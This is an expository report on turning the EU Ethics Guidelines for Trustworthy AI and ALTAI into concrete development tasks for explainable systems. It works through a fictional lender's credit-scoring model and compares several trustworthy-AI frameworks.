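# Applying the EU Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI in the development of explainable systems

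## The guidelines, explainable systems and the development lifecycle

The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI (the Guidelines) are a voluntary framework for organisations that build or use artificial intelligence. A group of experts appointed by the European Commission published them on 8 April 2019. The Guidelines contain four ethical principles and seven requirements. One of the requirements, transparency, includes making sure people can get an explanation of what an AI system has decided about them. The experts left it to developers to implement the principles and requirements in software.

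A fictional lender can serve as an example of those developers. It takes loan applications online and feeds each applicant's income, debts and repayment record into a model that estimates the risk of default. A credit officer sees the estimate and grants or refuses the loan. Rejected applicants will probably want to know why, and the officer needs a way to judge whether to trust the estimate.

### How the Guidelines came about

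The Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG) in June 2018. According to Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group, it had to draft the ethics guidelines and a set of recommendations on policy and investment. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2019), who was a member, reported in slides that 23 of the 52 members came from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, and that only four were philosophers.

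The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published a first version of the guidelines, *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), on 18 December 2018. Its five principles came from the AI4People project, which had reduced several dozen earlier principles to the four classic ones of medical ethics (do good, do no harm, respect autonomy, be just) and added a fifth, explicability. The draft derived ten requirements from these principles. The public could comment until 1 February 2019. *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a European Commission policy paper that accompanied the final text, reports that 511 organisations, companies, individuals and others did so.

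Much of the revision consisted of regrouping the draft's requirements. The revised guidelines merged four pairs: robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, human oversight and respect for autonomy, and non-discrimination and "design for all". They also added societal and environmental well-being, bringing the total to seven requirements. They dropped "Do good" from the list of principles and made compliance with the law, which the draft had included under "ethical purpose", a separate component.

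One change to the draft was substantive. The draft had a section on uses of AI that raise critical concerns, including covert AI systems, the scoring of citizens and lethal autonomous weapons, and the members stated that they had not agreed on it. The final text still discusses such uses but rules none of them out. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, reported that industry representatives in the group had succeeded in deleting the non-negotiable principles. In a piece that appears as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger described the outcome as a compromise he was not proud of, and also as the best text in the world on its subject. The Guidelines are therefore almost entirely about how to build a system, and offer developers little help in deciding whether to build it.

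### What the final text contains

In the final text, trustworthy AI has three components. It complies with all applicable law, adheres to ethical principles and values, and is robust both technically and in its social setting, because a well-intentioned system can still do damage by failing. The HLEG took lawfulness as given and wrote its guidance on the other two.

The first of the four principles, respect for human autonomy, means that people who deal with an AI system keep control over their own decisions and that the system does not coerce, deceive or manipulate them. The second, prevention of harm, calls for particular care where one side, such as a lender dealing with an applicant, has more power or information than the other. The third, fairness, has a substantive side, which covers unfair bias and the distribution of benefits and costs, and a procedural side, which covers the ability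 to contest a decision and obtain redress. The HLEG notes that people can contest a decision only if someone identifiable is accountable for it and the decision process can be explained, so the fourth principle, explicability, supports fairness.

These principles are too general to build software from, so the HLEG derived seven key requirements from them and divided each into sub-requirements. The right-hand column below gives one example of each key requirement at the fictional lender.

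| Key requirement | Sub-requirements | One instance at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Fundamental rights; human agency; human oversight | The credit officer can overrule the score |
| Technical robustness and safety | Resilience to attack and security; fallback plan and general safety; accuracy; reliability and reproducibility | The same application, entered twice, gets the same score |
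| Privacy and data governance | Respect for privacy and data protection; quality and integrity of data; access to data | Only staff with a stated need can open an applicant's bank records |
| Transparency | Traceability; explainability; communication | A refused applicant learns the main reasons |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoidance of unfair bias; accessibility and universal design; stakeholder participation | The lender compares refusal rates between men and women |
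| Societal and environmental well-being | Sustainable and environmentally friendly AI; social impact; society and democracy | The lender checks whether scoring cuts a whole district off from credit |
| Accountability | Auditability; minimisation and reporting of negative impacts; trade-offs; redress | An applicant can have a person review the refusal |

Three of these terms have similar meanings. Traceability means that the developer documents the data, how it was gathered and labelled, the algorithms and the system's decisions, so that someone can find the cause of a bad result. Explainability means that people can understand those decisions and the related human decisions. Communication means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, and what it can and cannot do. Traceability does not guarantee explainability, since the lender could have complete logs and still be unable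 to give an applicant a reason she understands.

The HLEG treats all seven requirements as equally important. A developer of an explainable system will spend most effort on transparency, but will repeatedly have to consider the others. The officer cannot oversee a score without seeing its basis, and an auditor looking for bias needs some account of how the model weighs its inputs. Privacy can conflict with transparency if explaining one decision would reveal data about other people.

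The European Commission called the Guidelines non-binding and said that they create no new legal obligations, but it supported the seven requirements and encouraged organisations to apply them. It also noted that many existing EU laws already reflect one or more of the requirements. For the lender, the obvious example is data protection law, which gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions.

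The last chapter of the Guidelines is an assessment list, with a set of questions under each key requirement. The HLEG states there that compliance with the list is not evidence of legal compliance and that the list is not intended as guidance on how to comply with the law. A lender therefore cannot use good answers to prove its legal compliance to a court or supervisor. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) records that organisations tried out the list until 1 December 2019. The HLEG issued a revised version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), in July 2020, when its mandate ended. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, has since made parts of what the Guidelines ask binding for some systems.

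### Interpretable models and added explanations

An explainable system is an AI system built to give reasons for its outputs. *XAIR* (2023), a review of 227 articles on explainable AI, divides such a system into a model, which produces predictions, and an explanation method, which produces reasons for them. The system usually also has an interface that shows the predictions and reasons.

Some models need no separate method, because a person can read them. These are interpretable or "white-box" models, such as linear formulas, small decision trees and sets of rules. Suppose the lender uses this one, with figures invented for the purpose:

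z = −4 + 3 × (share of income that goes on debt) + 0.8 × (missed payments in two years) − 0.1 × (years in current job)

The number z is the log-odds of default, a scale on which 0 means an even chance. The formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts it into a probability. For an applicant who spends half her income on debt, has missed two payments and has held her job for three years, z is −4 + 1.5 + 1.6 − 0.3 = −1.2, which gives a default risk of about 23%. The lender refuses anyone above 20%, so it refuses her.

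The formula yields several kinds of explanation. Its coefficients are a global explanation, which covers the whole model. Each missed payment, for example, adds 0.8 to any applicant's z. The terms in her own sum are a local explanation, which covers a single decision. Her missed payments contributed 1.6, more than her debts did. An explanation like this, which assigns each input a share of the output, is called an attribution. The lender could also give her a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the input would have changed the output. With one missed payment instead of two, her risk would have been about 12% and she would have got the loan. All of these explanations are exact because they come directly from the calculation that produced the score.

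Suppose the lender replaces the formula with an ensemble that adds together the outputs of several hundred decision trees. A person could read any one tree, but nobody can read the sum of them all. *XAIR* classes ensembles with neural networks as "black-box" models, too large and too non-linear for people to follow, and notes that the same properties let them capture relationships that simpler models miss. The developer therefore has to add the explanation afterwards, with a post-hoc method. In one common approach, a second program makes many slightly altered copies of the application, records how the score changes for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. That formula supplies the attribution.

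The result looks just like the attribution from the readable model, but it is an estimate and can be wrong. Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes, and an explanation can be easy to understand but have poor fidelity. The applicant reading her refusal letter has no way to tell whether its explanation has good fidelity. If the letter attributes the refusal to missed payments when the trees' output depended mostly on her short time in the job, she may spend a year fixing the wrong thing.

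Local and global explanations also serve different needs, and neither is a good substitute for the other. The applicant mainly wants a local explanation of her own case. An auditor who suspects discrimination needs a global explanation of the system's general pattern of decisions, which a hundred plausible explanations of single refusals may never reveal.

Papers in this field often say that interpretable models are less accurate, and *XAIR* repeats this as the usual case. A developer should measure whether it holds for their own system. For a lender with a few dozen columns of financial data, the loss of accuracy from using a readable model may be small, and an experiment on past loans is enough to check.

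The HLEG's notion of explainability is wider than what an explanation method can deliver, because it also covers the human decisions around the system. It includes how far the score shapes what the organisation decides, why the developers designed the system as they did, and why the organisation uses it. People have to write these explanations down, since no algorithm outputs the lender's reason for scoring applicants or how often its officers depart from the score.

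### The principle of explicability and its fallback

AI4People introduced the term "explicability" to cover both intelligibility and explainability, and so to capture the need for accountability as well as transparency. In the HLEG's final wording, the principle requires that processes be transparent, that organisations communicate openly what their AI systems can do and what they are for, and that decisions be explainable, to the extent possible, to those directly or indirectly affected. The HLEG's reason is that without this information a person cannot properly contest a decision.

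The HLEG calls for explainability only "to the extent possible", accepting that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output or which combination of inputs contributed to it. In these black-box cases, other measures may be required instead, such as traceability, auditability and transparent communication about the system's capabilities, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights.

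How much explicability a system needs depends heavily on the context and on how severe the consequences are if the output is wrong. The HLEG contrasts poor shopping recommendations, which raise little ethical concern, with a system that helps decide whether a prisoner gets parole. A loan refusal falls between the two, nearer to parole if the money is for a home. A lender might also use a model to queue incoming applications. A mistake there delays an applicant by a day or two, so a general notice about how the queue works could well be enough.

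The principle of explicability was stricter in the December 2018 draft. In that draft, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence tied explicability to informed consent and wrote that people may request evidence of the parameters and instructions behind an AI decision. The draft wording of the principle had no fallback for black boxes.

The final wording is hard for a developer to apply for two reasons. First, the HLEG gives no test for when an explanation is impossible. Post-hoc methods will produce some explanation for nearly any model, so taken literally the fallback would almost never apply. If an explanation has to be faithful to count, the fallback might apply quite often, but somebody has to decide how much fidelity is enough, and the Guidelines set no figure. Second, the developer may not have needed a black box. A lender that picks a tree ensemble when a readable formula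 would have done nearly as well has itself made explanation impossible. Nothing in the principle expressly stops it from then relying on the fallback, although it seems more sensible to read "to the extent possible" as covering the choice of model.

The second difficulty is that the fallback measures, such as logs and audits, mostly help inspectors and the lender's own engineers. They do little for the refused applicant, who will never see them, although the reason for the principle was to let her contest the decision. An audit might well uncover a fault that affects her, and she would benefit then, but she cannot use an audit trail to argue that the lender got her case wrong. The fallback therefore seems to be a weaker protection, and weakest in the high-stakes cases where the severity rule requires the most explanation.

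### The five phases of development

Software engineers commonly divide the development lifecycle into requirements analysis, design, implementation, evaluation and deployment. *XAIR* sorts the research on explainable AI by these same phases. Each phase produces something that the next one uses.

Requirements analysis produces a specification, which lists the system requirements as testable statements of what the system must do. For the lender, one requirement could be "The officer sees the three inputs that raised the risk estimate most." During design, the developers decide how to meet the specification by choosing a type of model, a way of explaining its outputs and a layout for the screen on which the officer reads them. Implementation turns the design into running code and, in a system that learns, a trained model. Evaluation produces test results and a decision, based on those results,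 to release the system or send it back. Deployment puts the system into daily use, where it generates logs, complaints and requests for repairs.

For ordinary software this sequence works fairly well, because the code determines what the program does. In machine learning, the system's behaviour also depends on the data. Two lenders could run identical code and refuse different people because they trained it on different loan histories. Choosing and checking data is therefore part of development, and a specification that covers only the code leaves out much of what matters. The European Commission wants developers to test and document data sets at each step, from planning and training to deployment, and to do the same for systems they bought from someone else.

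Development also continues after release, because the lender will retrain its model as new repayment records come in. Each retraining can change the model even if nobody edits the code, so explanations that had good fidelity in March may no longer have it in June. Strictly speaking, each new version needs at least part of the evaluation again, and the logs have to record which version scored each applicant.

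A model can go wrong even if nobody changes it. If interest rates rise, or the lender starts advertising to students, the people applying no longer resemble the people in the training data, and the risk estimates become less accurate. Somebody has to monitor for this after deployment and have the authority to act on it. The five phases therefore form a loop, because deployment feeds back into requirements and data.

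The HLEG asks organisations to apply the key requirements throughout a system's entire life cycle, which it takes to include development, deployment and use, and it calls this a continuous process. It expects developers to apply the requirements in design and development, and organisations that deploy a system to make sure that it meets them. End-users and the wider public should know about the requirements and be able to ask that others uphold them. The HLEG also makes scattered remarks on timing, such as the advice to begin testing as early as possible.

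The Guidelines do not assign their requirements to development phases. Their assessment list is organised by requirement, so all the questions about transparency appear together, whether the answer depends on a choice made in the first week or on records from the third year of operation. The order in which the lender addresses the questions can determine whether it is still able to answer them. If the team first considers explainability during evaluation, it has already chosen and trained the tree ensemble, perhaps without recording which version of the data it used. It can still add a post-hoc method, but it can no longer easily change the model, and it may have lost the traceability that the fallback relies on.

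The Guidelines set requirements but do not assign them to phases of software development, and neither software engineering nor research on explainable AI has done so yet. Around 44% of the articles reviewed in *XAIR* concern the design of explanation methods, while about 6% concern requirements analysis. *XAIR* also reports that hardly any development process exists for explainable software. A team that wants to apply the Guidelines therefore has to decide for itself which requirements to address in each phase.

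## From ethical principle to development task

To build a principle such as explicability into a system, a team has to turn the sub-requirements into statements that a developer can implement and a tester can check. The full sequence is principle, key requirement, sub-requirement, assessment question, system requirement, artefact, test, evidence and responsible person. The HLEG wrote the first four, and the developers have to supply the rest, which involves most of the hard decisions.

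### The lender's model

A very small model can illustrate this path with numbers. Suppose the fictional lender replaces its estimate of default risk with a creditworthiness score, so a higher number is now better for the applicant. The model has two yes-or-no inputs: whether the applicant has a stable income and whether she is free of arrears (overdue payments on earlier debts). The lender approves loans with a score of 0.6 or higher.

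| Stable income | No arrears | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.2 | Refusal |
| Yes | No | 0.5 | Refusal |
| No | Yes | 0.3 | Refusal |
| Yes | Yes | 0.8 | Approval |

Only applicants with a stable income and no arrears get the loan. The two inputs also reinforce each other, since a stable income adds 0.3 to the score of someone with arrears but 0.5 to the score of someone without.

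Somebody at the lender has to define the inputs by deciding how many months of regular pay make an income stable and how old a missed payment must be before it stops counting. A program applies these rules to payslips and a credit bureau's report, and passes two answers to the model. A mistake in the rules can lead the lender to refuse an applicant the loan even if the model works as designed. As before, a credit officer sees the score and can overrule it.

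### What each step decides and what it can lose

The HLEG split the two sides of the fairness principle, for example, when it derived its key requirements. It put outcomes mostly under "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness" and redress under "accountability". A lender that works only through the requirement with "fairness" in its name will miss the half of the principle that covers redress.

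The team then decides which sub-requirements apply to its system. Avoidance of unfair bias plainly applies to lending. Accessibility does too, because an applicant who cannot complete the online form with a screen reader never gets a score. This sub-requirement is easier to overlook because it seems to concern the website rather than the model.

An assessment question restates a sub-requirement in a form that an organisation can answer. *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham, 2023) quotes an ALTAI question about whether the organisation has established a strategy or a set of procedures to avoid bias. The lender could truthfully answer yes and still treat women unfairly, because having a procedure does not guarantee that it works.

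Writing the system requirement takes the most judgement, since the team has to choose a definition and usually a number. Suppose that "stable income" means a permanent full-time contract, which 80% of male applicants and 60% of female applicants have, and that 90% of each group are free of arrears whether or not their income is stable. The lender will then approve 72% of men and 54% of women. The model will always meet a requirement that applicants with the same two answers get the same score, but it will fail a requirement that women's approval rate be at least 90% of men's, since 54 is 75% of 72. Both requirements are reasonable readings of "avoid unfair bias", but once the team has written one into the specification, nobody is likely to consider the other.

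The lender might be able to meet the stricter requirement without changing the model. It could, for example, accept twelve months of regular pay under any contract as stable. If 75% of women then qualified and the share of men who qualified stayed the same, it would approve 67.5% of women, about 94% of the men's rate. It would still have to check that the looser rule predicts repayment as well as the old one.

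An artefact is anything the team produces to meet a system requirement or to show that it has done so, such as code, a data set, a log or a manual. To compare approval rates, the lender needs to know applicants' sex, but it will not want that information in the model, so it needs a separate data set with restricted access. If nobody plans for this during design, the lender will not have the data to run the test later.

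A test consists of a procedure and a pass mark, and it can miss anything its designers left out. For example, comparing a lender's decisions for men and women will not show that the lender refuses nearly everyone under 25.

Evidence is the record of a test, detailed enough for an outsider to judge or repeat it. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* has a table of what a developer should demonstrate for ALTAI requirements, with examples of suitable evidence. For transparency, these include explanations of individual cases and logs of where the data and models came from. Evidence goes out of date whenever the lender retrains the model.

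Finally, a named person has to answer for the result. In *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence*, guidance for EU-funded research projects, Dainow and Brey (2021) want each organisation to identify the people responsible for ethical governance and give them the authority to enforce their decisions. They suggest that in a small organisation a senior developer could do this part-time. Although this step comes last on the path, the lender should appoint the person early, because someone who takes over just before release can do little except approve or delay it.

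Dainow and Brey describe a similar progression in five layers, from principles through ethical requirements, guidelines and development methodologies to individual tools. Writing out every step also lets people trace them backwards. A developer who finds an odd field in the database can see which principle it serves before deleting it, and an auditor can look for parts of a principle that no test covers.

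### The methods in the Guidelines

The HLEG did offer developers some help with the later steps, in the form of five technical and eight non-technical methods.

The most concrete of these is about the system's architecture. The HLEG suggests turning requirements into rules that constrain the system, with a "white list" of behaviours that it must always follow and a "black list" of behaviours that it must never show. A separate process can then monitor whether the running system obeys the rules. The lender's white list could include writing a log entry before showing any score, and its black list could include sending a refusal letter that no officer has confirmed. Rules like these only work for behaviour that a program can check, so someone would have to define unfair treatment before "Never treat an applicant unfairly" could be useful on a black list.

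For systems that learn and adapt, the HLEG adds the sense-plan-act cycle from robotics and wants developers to build the requirements into all three stages. The cycle suits a robot better than a lending model, which does not plan, although detecting a missing input would be a fair equivalent of sensing.

The HLEG uses the term "values by design" for explicit links between abstract principles and specific implementation decisions, which cover the whole path from principle to artefact. Engineers already work this way on privacy and security. However, the HLEG does not set out the steps, so a team with no experience of such work gets no procedure for achieving this aim.

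The HLEG refers developers to research on explainable AI for explanation methods and concedes that neural networks remain an open challenge. Its advice on testing is more detailed. Conventional software tests are not enough, because some failures appear only when a system processes realistic data. The HLEG wants developers to test the data, any pre-trained models and the system as a whole, to use several metrics, and to bring in "red teams", people who try to make the system fail. It also proposes quality indicators that would cover both how well developers trained and tested the system and the usual software measures, such as reliability and ease of maintenance. It does not set target values for them. For the lender, a good indicator might be the share of past scores that it can reproduce.

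The non-technical methods are regulation, codes of conduct, standardisation, certification, governance frameworks, education, stakeholder participation and diverse design teams. A single lender has little influence over regulation or standards, but it can write a code of conduct, train its officers and put a person or a board in charge of ethics. Software cannot replace these methods because it cannot appoint someone to answer for a refusal. The HLEG does not tie any of the thirteen methods to a particular sub-requirement or phase, so a team can choose freely among them but can easily overlook one that it needs.

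### From the pilot list to ALTAI

The assessment list was the HLEG's main attempt to bring the key requirements closer to practice. More than 350 stakeholders took part in the pilot, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, reports that they could respond through an online survey, in-depth interviews or the AI Alliance, the Commission's online forum. The stakeholders wanted a more feasible list, with better content and structure and a clearer relation to existing rules and good practice.

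In response, the HLEG shortened the list, removed overlapping questions and cut adjectives that were open to interpretation. It separated legal obligations from recommendations and added jumps so users could skip questions that did not apply. It released ALTAI as a document and an online tool.

*From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, an article on AI tools in hospitals, counts 63 questions in ALTAI, grouped under the seven key requirements. *How to complete ALTAI*, by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, recommends that a team of designers and developers, data scientists, procurement and legal officers, managers, and the front-end staff who will work with the system answer them together. In the online tool, questions on a white background are for describing the system, and answers to blue questions feed into recommendations. Where the text is red, the organisation rates its own compliance. The tool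 then draws a diagram of the seven self-assessed scores and lists its recommendations, which only the organisation can see.

These scores are hard to interpret. Radclyffe and colleagues point out that the tool does not show how much each answer contributes to them, or what it does with written answers. *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* describes one assessment in which the two requirements with lower scores received no recommendations.

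The revision improved the questions on traceability. The pilot question, reprinted in *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI*, was whether the organisation had established measures that can ensure traceability. In ALTAI, the HLEG instead asks whether the organisation can trace which data, and which model or rules, led to a particular decision, which a developer can check by trying to trace a real one.

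ALTAI covers explainability less thoroughly than the HLEG's pilot list did. The pilot list asked whether developers designed the system with interpretability in mind from the start, and whether they tried to use the simplest and most interpretable model possible. ALTAI asks only whether the organisation explained the system's decisions to users and whether it continuously surveys them to find out if they understand. The survey is a good idea, but both questions concern a system that already exists, so they give a lender that has chosen an uninterpretable model no reason to reconsider.

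Both questions also mention only users. At the lender, the user is the credit officer, while the applicant belongs to the group that ALTAI elsewhere calls subjects. The introduction to these questions refers to the people affected by decisions, but a lender that briefed its officers and told applicants nothing could still answer yes to both.

ALTAI also doesn't specify when a measure is sufficient. In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) applied it to a prototype that brakes a car when it detects a pedestrian. They found the questions on technical robustness very broad, so the developers had to argue for themselves that their measures were sufficient. They would like ALTAI to refer to existing safety and security standards, and to have variants for different stages of the life cycle. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine* makes the related point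 that a yes or no answer is not sufficient, because the designer has to justify choosing one safeguard over another.

The HLEG recommends a fundamental rights impact assessment before ALTAI is used, to establish whether the system could, for example, discriminate or restrict people's freedoms. Radclyffe and colleagues criticise ALTAI because omitting this assessment, or doing badly in it, has no significant effect on the result. Gavornik, Podroužek and colleagues, in *Utilising the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, consider ALTAI suitable as the core of an ethics assessment, provided that organisations supplement it with other tools. For a developer, the most important addition is a system requirement to support each answer.

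### Traceability at the lender

The table below traces how the ethical principle behind traceability becomes a task with a responsible person for the two-input model. The lender chose the figures itself, since neither the Guidelines nor ALTAI contains any.

| Step | At the lender | What can go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Explicability, so that a refused applicant can contest the decision | The applicant, if developers think only of their own debugging |
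| Key requirement | Transparency | Privacy, since every log entry holds personal data |
| Sub-requirement | Traceability | The officer's part, if the team traces only the model |
| Assessment question | Can the lender trace a decision back to its data and its model? | How far back, and how quickly |
| System requirement | For any decision in the past three years, staff can retrieve the inputs, their sources, the versions of the model and input rules, the score and the officer's decision within one working day, and can recompute the score | Anything not on the list, such as notes of phone calls |
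| Artefact | A decision log and an archive of models and input rules | Old versions, if the archive keeps only the latest |
| Test | Recompute 200 random past scores; plant ten input errors and ask an engineer to find the causes | Rare faults |
| Evidence | A dated report that lists the versions tested and every failure | Validity after the next change |
| Responsible person | The head of credit systems, who can stop a release | Real authority, if the sales department can overrule her |

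Suppose an applicant with a stable income scores 0.5 and is refused a loan. She complains that she has no arrears. The log shows that the model received "yes" for stable income and "no" for no arrears, and that the second answer came from a credit bureau report. The report lists one late payment from four years ago, but the lender's rule is supposed to ignore anything older than two years. The archive shows that a programmer dropped the time limit by mistake in the latest version of the rule. With the correct answer, she would have scored 0.8 and got the loan. The lender can then search the log for everyone else it refused under that version.

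If the lender had logged only the inputs and the score, staff would have put "yes" and "no" back into the model, got 0.5 again and concluded that nothing was wrong. Recomputing a score shows that the log matches the model, but not that the inputs were true. The lender therefore also needs to run the test with planted errors and record where each input came from.

A random sample of 200 log entries can also miss rare faults. If 2% of all entries are faulty, the chance that the sample contains none of them is 0.98^200, or about 2%, so the test will almost certainly reveal the problem. If only one entry in a thousand is faulty, that chance rises to 0.999^200, or about 82%. The head of credit systems has to decide whether that risk is acceptable, or whether the software should also check every entry as it writes it.

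The lender has to make some of these decisions early. Borg and colleagues planned four versions of their braking system. Only the two with a network connection store camera images, radar data and the system's output so that engineers can investigate a wrong decision afterwards. Similarly, the lender cannot reconstruct an input rule that it overwrote last year.

Privacy limits logging because a complete log identifies people with money problems. Dainow and Brey warn that even error logs can needlessly expose personal data. The lender should write the log's deletion date and access restrictions into the system requirement rather than leave them to whoever manages the database.

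### The seven key requirements in the five phases

Traceability requires work in all five phases, from setting the retention period in the specification to handling complaints after release. The same applies to the other key requirements, although the amount of work differs. Each filled cell in the matrix below gives one task for the lender.

| Key requirement | Requirements analysis | Design | Implementation | Evaluation | Deployment |
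|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Decide when an officer may overrule a score | Put the overrule button next to the score | Block refusal letters until an officer confirms them | Show officers some wrong scores and count how many they catch | Review each month how often officers overrule |
| Technical robustness and safety | Set the longest outage the lender can accept | Plan manual assessment as a fallback | Reject applications with missing or impossible values | Enter the same application twice and compare the scores | Raise an alarm when applicants no longer resemble the training data |
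| Privacy and data governance | Justify every data field | Replace names with codes in the training data | Keep bank details out of error logs | Try to open records from an unauthorised account | Delete records on their deletion date |
| Transparency | List who needs which reasons | Choose a model whose decisions the team can explain | Log inputs, sources, versions and scores | Recompute a sample of past scores | Tell applicants that a model scores them |
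| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Agree on a definition of fairness with affected groups | Check who is missing from the loan history | Document each correction to the data | Compare approval rates between groups | Repeat the comparison after each retraining |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Ask whether scoring could cut a district off from credit | Prefer the smaller of two equally accurate models | Measure the electricity that training uses | | Compare lending by district every year |
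| Accountability | Name a person for each system requirement | Record each trade-off and who approved it | | Have an outside auditor repeat the main tests | Offer refused applicants a human review |

Two cells are empty because other cells already cover the work. The logging code that an auditor relies on falls under transparency, and the electricity measurement during implementation needs no separate evaluation.

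According to Radclyffe and colleagues, the HLEG's ALTAI has the most questions on technical robustness and safety, and the second most on diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. A developer of an explainable system may be inclined to concentrate on the transparency row, but there is a practical reason to work on these requirements too. If the same application gets 0.5 on Monday and 0.8 on Tuesday, the applicant will have reason to distrust both scores, even if the officer can explain each one well.

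Fairness work often produces extra documentation. Dainow and Brey note that developers who correct a data set for bias now also need to record that they did so and how. At the lender, this record would include the change from permanent contracts to twelve months of regular pay, and the approval rates before and after it.

Environmental well-being is the row that needs the least attention from a small lender. Training a model with two inputs uses almost no electricity, which one measurement can confirm. A large neural network would need more attention. The social part of the requirement is harder because the effect depends on what other lenders do. If five lenders all use similar models, a district can lose access to credit without any of them intending it. Borg and colleagues met a similar problem and concluded that a supplier of driver-assistance systems cannot deal with the larger societal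 and environmental questions in isolation. The lender can at least measure its own lending by district and pass the figures to someone who can see the whole market, such as the financial supervisor.

### Frameworks that attempt the mapping

Teams can use existing frameworks to draw up such a matrix, but most offer only partial support. *POLARIS* (Baldassarre, Caivano and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 138 frameworks for trustworthy AI and found that 55.2% supported only requirements gathering, while 5.7% covered all phases. Only 9.2% provided tools. Five frameworks that offer more support differ mainly in what a team has to provide and what it receives.

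For each phase, *XAIR* summarises research, including requirements to collect, design options, software libraries, ways to evaluate explanations and obstacles to deployment. A developer who already knows that the lender needs explanations will find useful starting points in it. Because it is about explainability, it does not show how to turn the other key requirements into tasks.

POLARIS gives much shorter answers. Baldassarre and colleagues sorted guidance from seven existing sources into spreadsheets for privacy, security, fairness and explainability. In the security sheet, a developer selects a development phase and a threat to find an action. For example, if the threat in the design phase is that attackers might tamper with the training data's labels, the action is to use reliable sources. In the explainability sheet, the developer selects the type of data and a local or global explanation.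 Some actions are more useful than others. A developer who is gathering requirements and wants to know how to explain a model's output is told to elicit explainability requirements, which only restates her task. POLARIS has no sheet for accountability, human oversight or environmental well-being.

In *A Nested Model for AI Design and Validation* (2024), Dubey, Yang and Hattab start from the law or guideline that a project must follow. They divide the work into five layers (regulation, domain, data, model and prediction), each with a set of questions. A team must meet the goals of one layer before it starts the next. The lender would first list the key requirements and the stakeholders, then ask a credit expert about the risks and requirements of lending, and only then look at data. At the model layer, the team checks whether an interpretable model could do the job before it turns to a black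 box. The HLEG had dropped this check from its assessment list.

The strict order suits a system that changes after release less well. If rising interest rates make the scores unreliable, the lender has to go back from predictions to data, and perhaps to its definition of a stable income. Some of the questions are also too general to guide a developer. The prediction-layer questions largely reword the model-layer ones, although the prediction layer requires local explanations and the model layer global ones.

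*Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) starts from problems. In software engineering, a pattern is a reusable solution to a recurring problem. The catalogue's patterns come from 205 academic and 69 industry or government sources and are grouped into patterns for governance, the development process and the product itself. Each entry gives the context, problem, solution, benefits, drawbacks, related patterns and known uses. For example, a regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product on a small scale under relaxed rules, but applying for one can cost extra and the product may behave differently on a larger scale. Few other frameworks list the drawbacks of a measure. The catalogue can also connect measures at different levels. An organisation may adopt a policy of keeping a bill of materials, a list of a system's software components, and the corresponding product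 pattern is a registry that stores these lists. A team does have to recognise its problem before it can use the catalogue, and a lender that has never thought about unfair input rules will not look for a solution to them.

The guidance by Dainow and Brey comes closest to fully translating the Guidelines into development tasks. A team maps its own way of working onto six phases, each with its own tasks: objectives, requirements, high-level design, data collection and preparation, detailed design and development, and testing. For traceability, developers must consider suitable measures for the entire life cycle. In high-level design, they plan an auditable record of how they select, acquire, store and use data, and include logs of how the system processes data internally. In one of the guidance's examples, a system that approves personal loans has to explain each decision in a form that people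 can read, whereas a system that manages appointments needs less transparency.

Dainow and Brey also say that a project should not proceed if the system's purpose is fundamentally incompatible with the ethical requirements, a decision the Guidelines hardly address. They place this check in the first phase, before the team has spent much money.

Their guidance also has gaps for a commercial lender. They wrote it for research proposals and treat deployment and use separately from the six phases. It contains many capitalised "MUST" statements, but it is not official EU guidance, and applicants for EU research funding do not have to follow it. It has six principles, compared with the HLEG's seven key requirements. None of the six is devoted to technical robustness and safety, so a lender that used only this guidance could easily neglect its fallback plan.

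| Framework | What goes in | What comes out | Main gap for the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| *XAIR* | Research on explainable AI | Findings for each of five phases | Covers explainability only |
| POLARIS, by Baldassarre and colleagues | A phase and a threat, or the kind of explanation wanted | An action | Covers four principles |
| The nested model, by Dubey and colleagues | A regulation and a planned system | Answers to questions at five layers | No layer for operation |
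| The pattern catalogue, by Lu and colleagues | A recurring problem | A solution with benefits and drawbacks | The team has to identify the problem |
| Ethics by design, by Dainow and Brey | Principles and the team's own development method | Tasks in six phases | No separate principle for robustness |

Industry bodies have also begun to publish such guidance. *Trustworthy & Responsible AI* (2026), from the German digital industry association Bitkom, has separate technical and organisational recommendations across the life cycle for fairness, explainability, and safety and security.

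The lender would probably do best to take its phases and tasks from ethics by design, add the robustness questions from ALTAI, and look up individual solutions in the pattern catalogue. It would still have to set its own thresholds, such as whether women's approval rate must reach 90% of men's or whether a log may contain one faulty entry in a thousand. These depend on how much a mistake would harm the people affected, which cannot be determined for a particular lender from a general framework.

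## Which stakeholders to involve, when and how

The lender's developers can only guess how much a wrong refusal harms an applicant unless they ask people who have been wrongly refused. The Guidelines encourage them to ask, but describe roles inside an organisation in much more detail than the people its system affects.

### Roles in the Guidelines

The HLEG distinguishes four groups of stakeholders. Developers research, design or build AI systems, and deployers use them in their own processes or to offer services to others. End-users engage with a system directly or indirectly, and the broader society consists of everyone else the system affects. Only developers and deployers have to apply the key requirements.

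The lender is both developer and deployer. The applicant is harder to classify because she fills in the form but never sees the score. Like ALTAI, Lu and colleagues separate users from the people a decision affects, and give loan applicants as an example of the second group.

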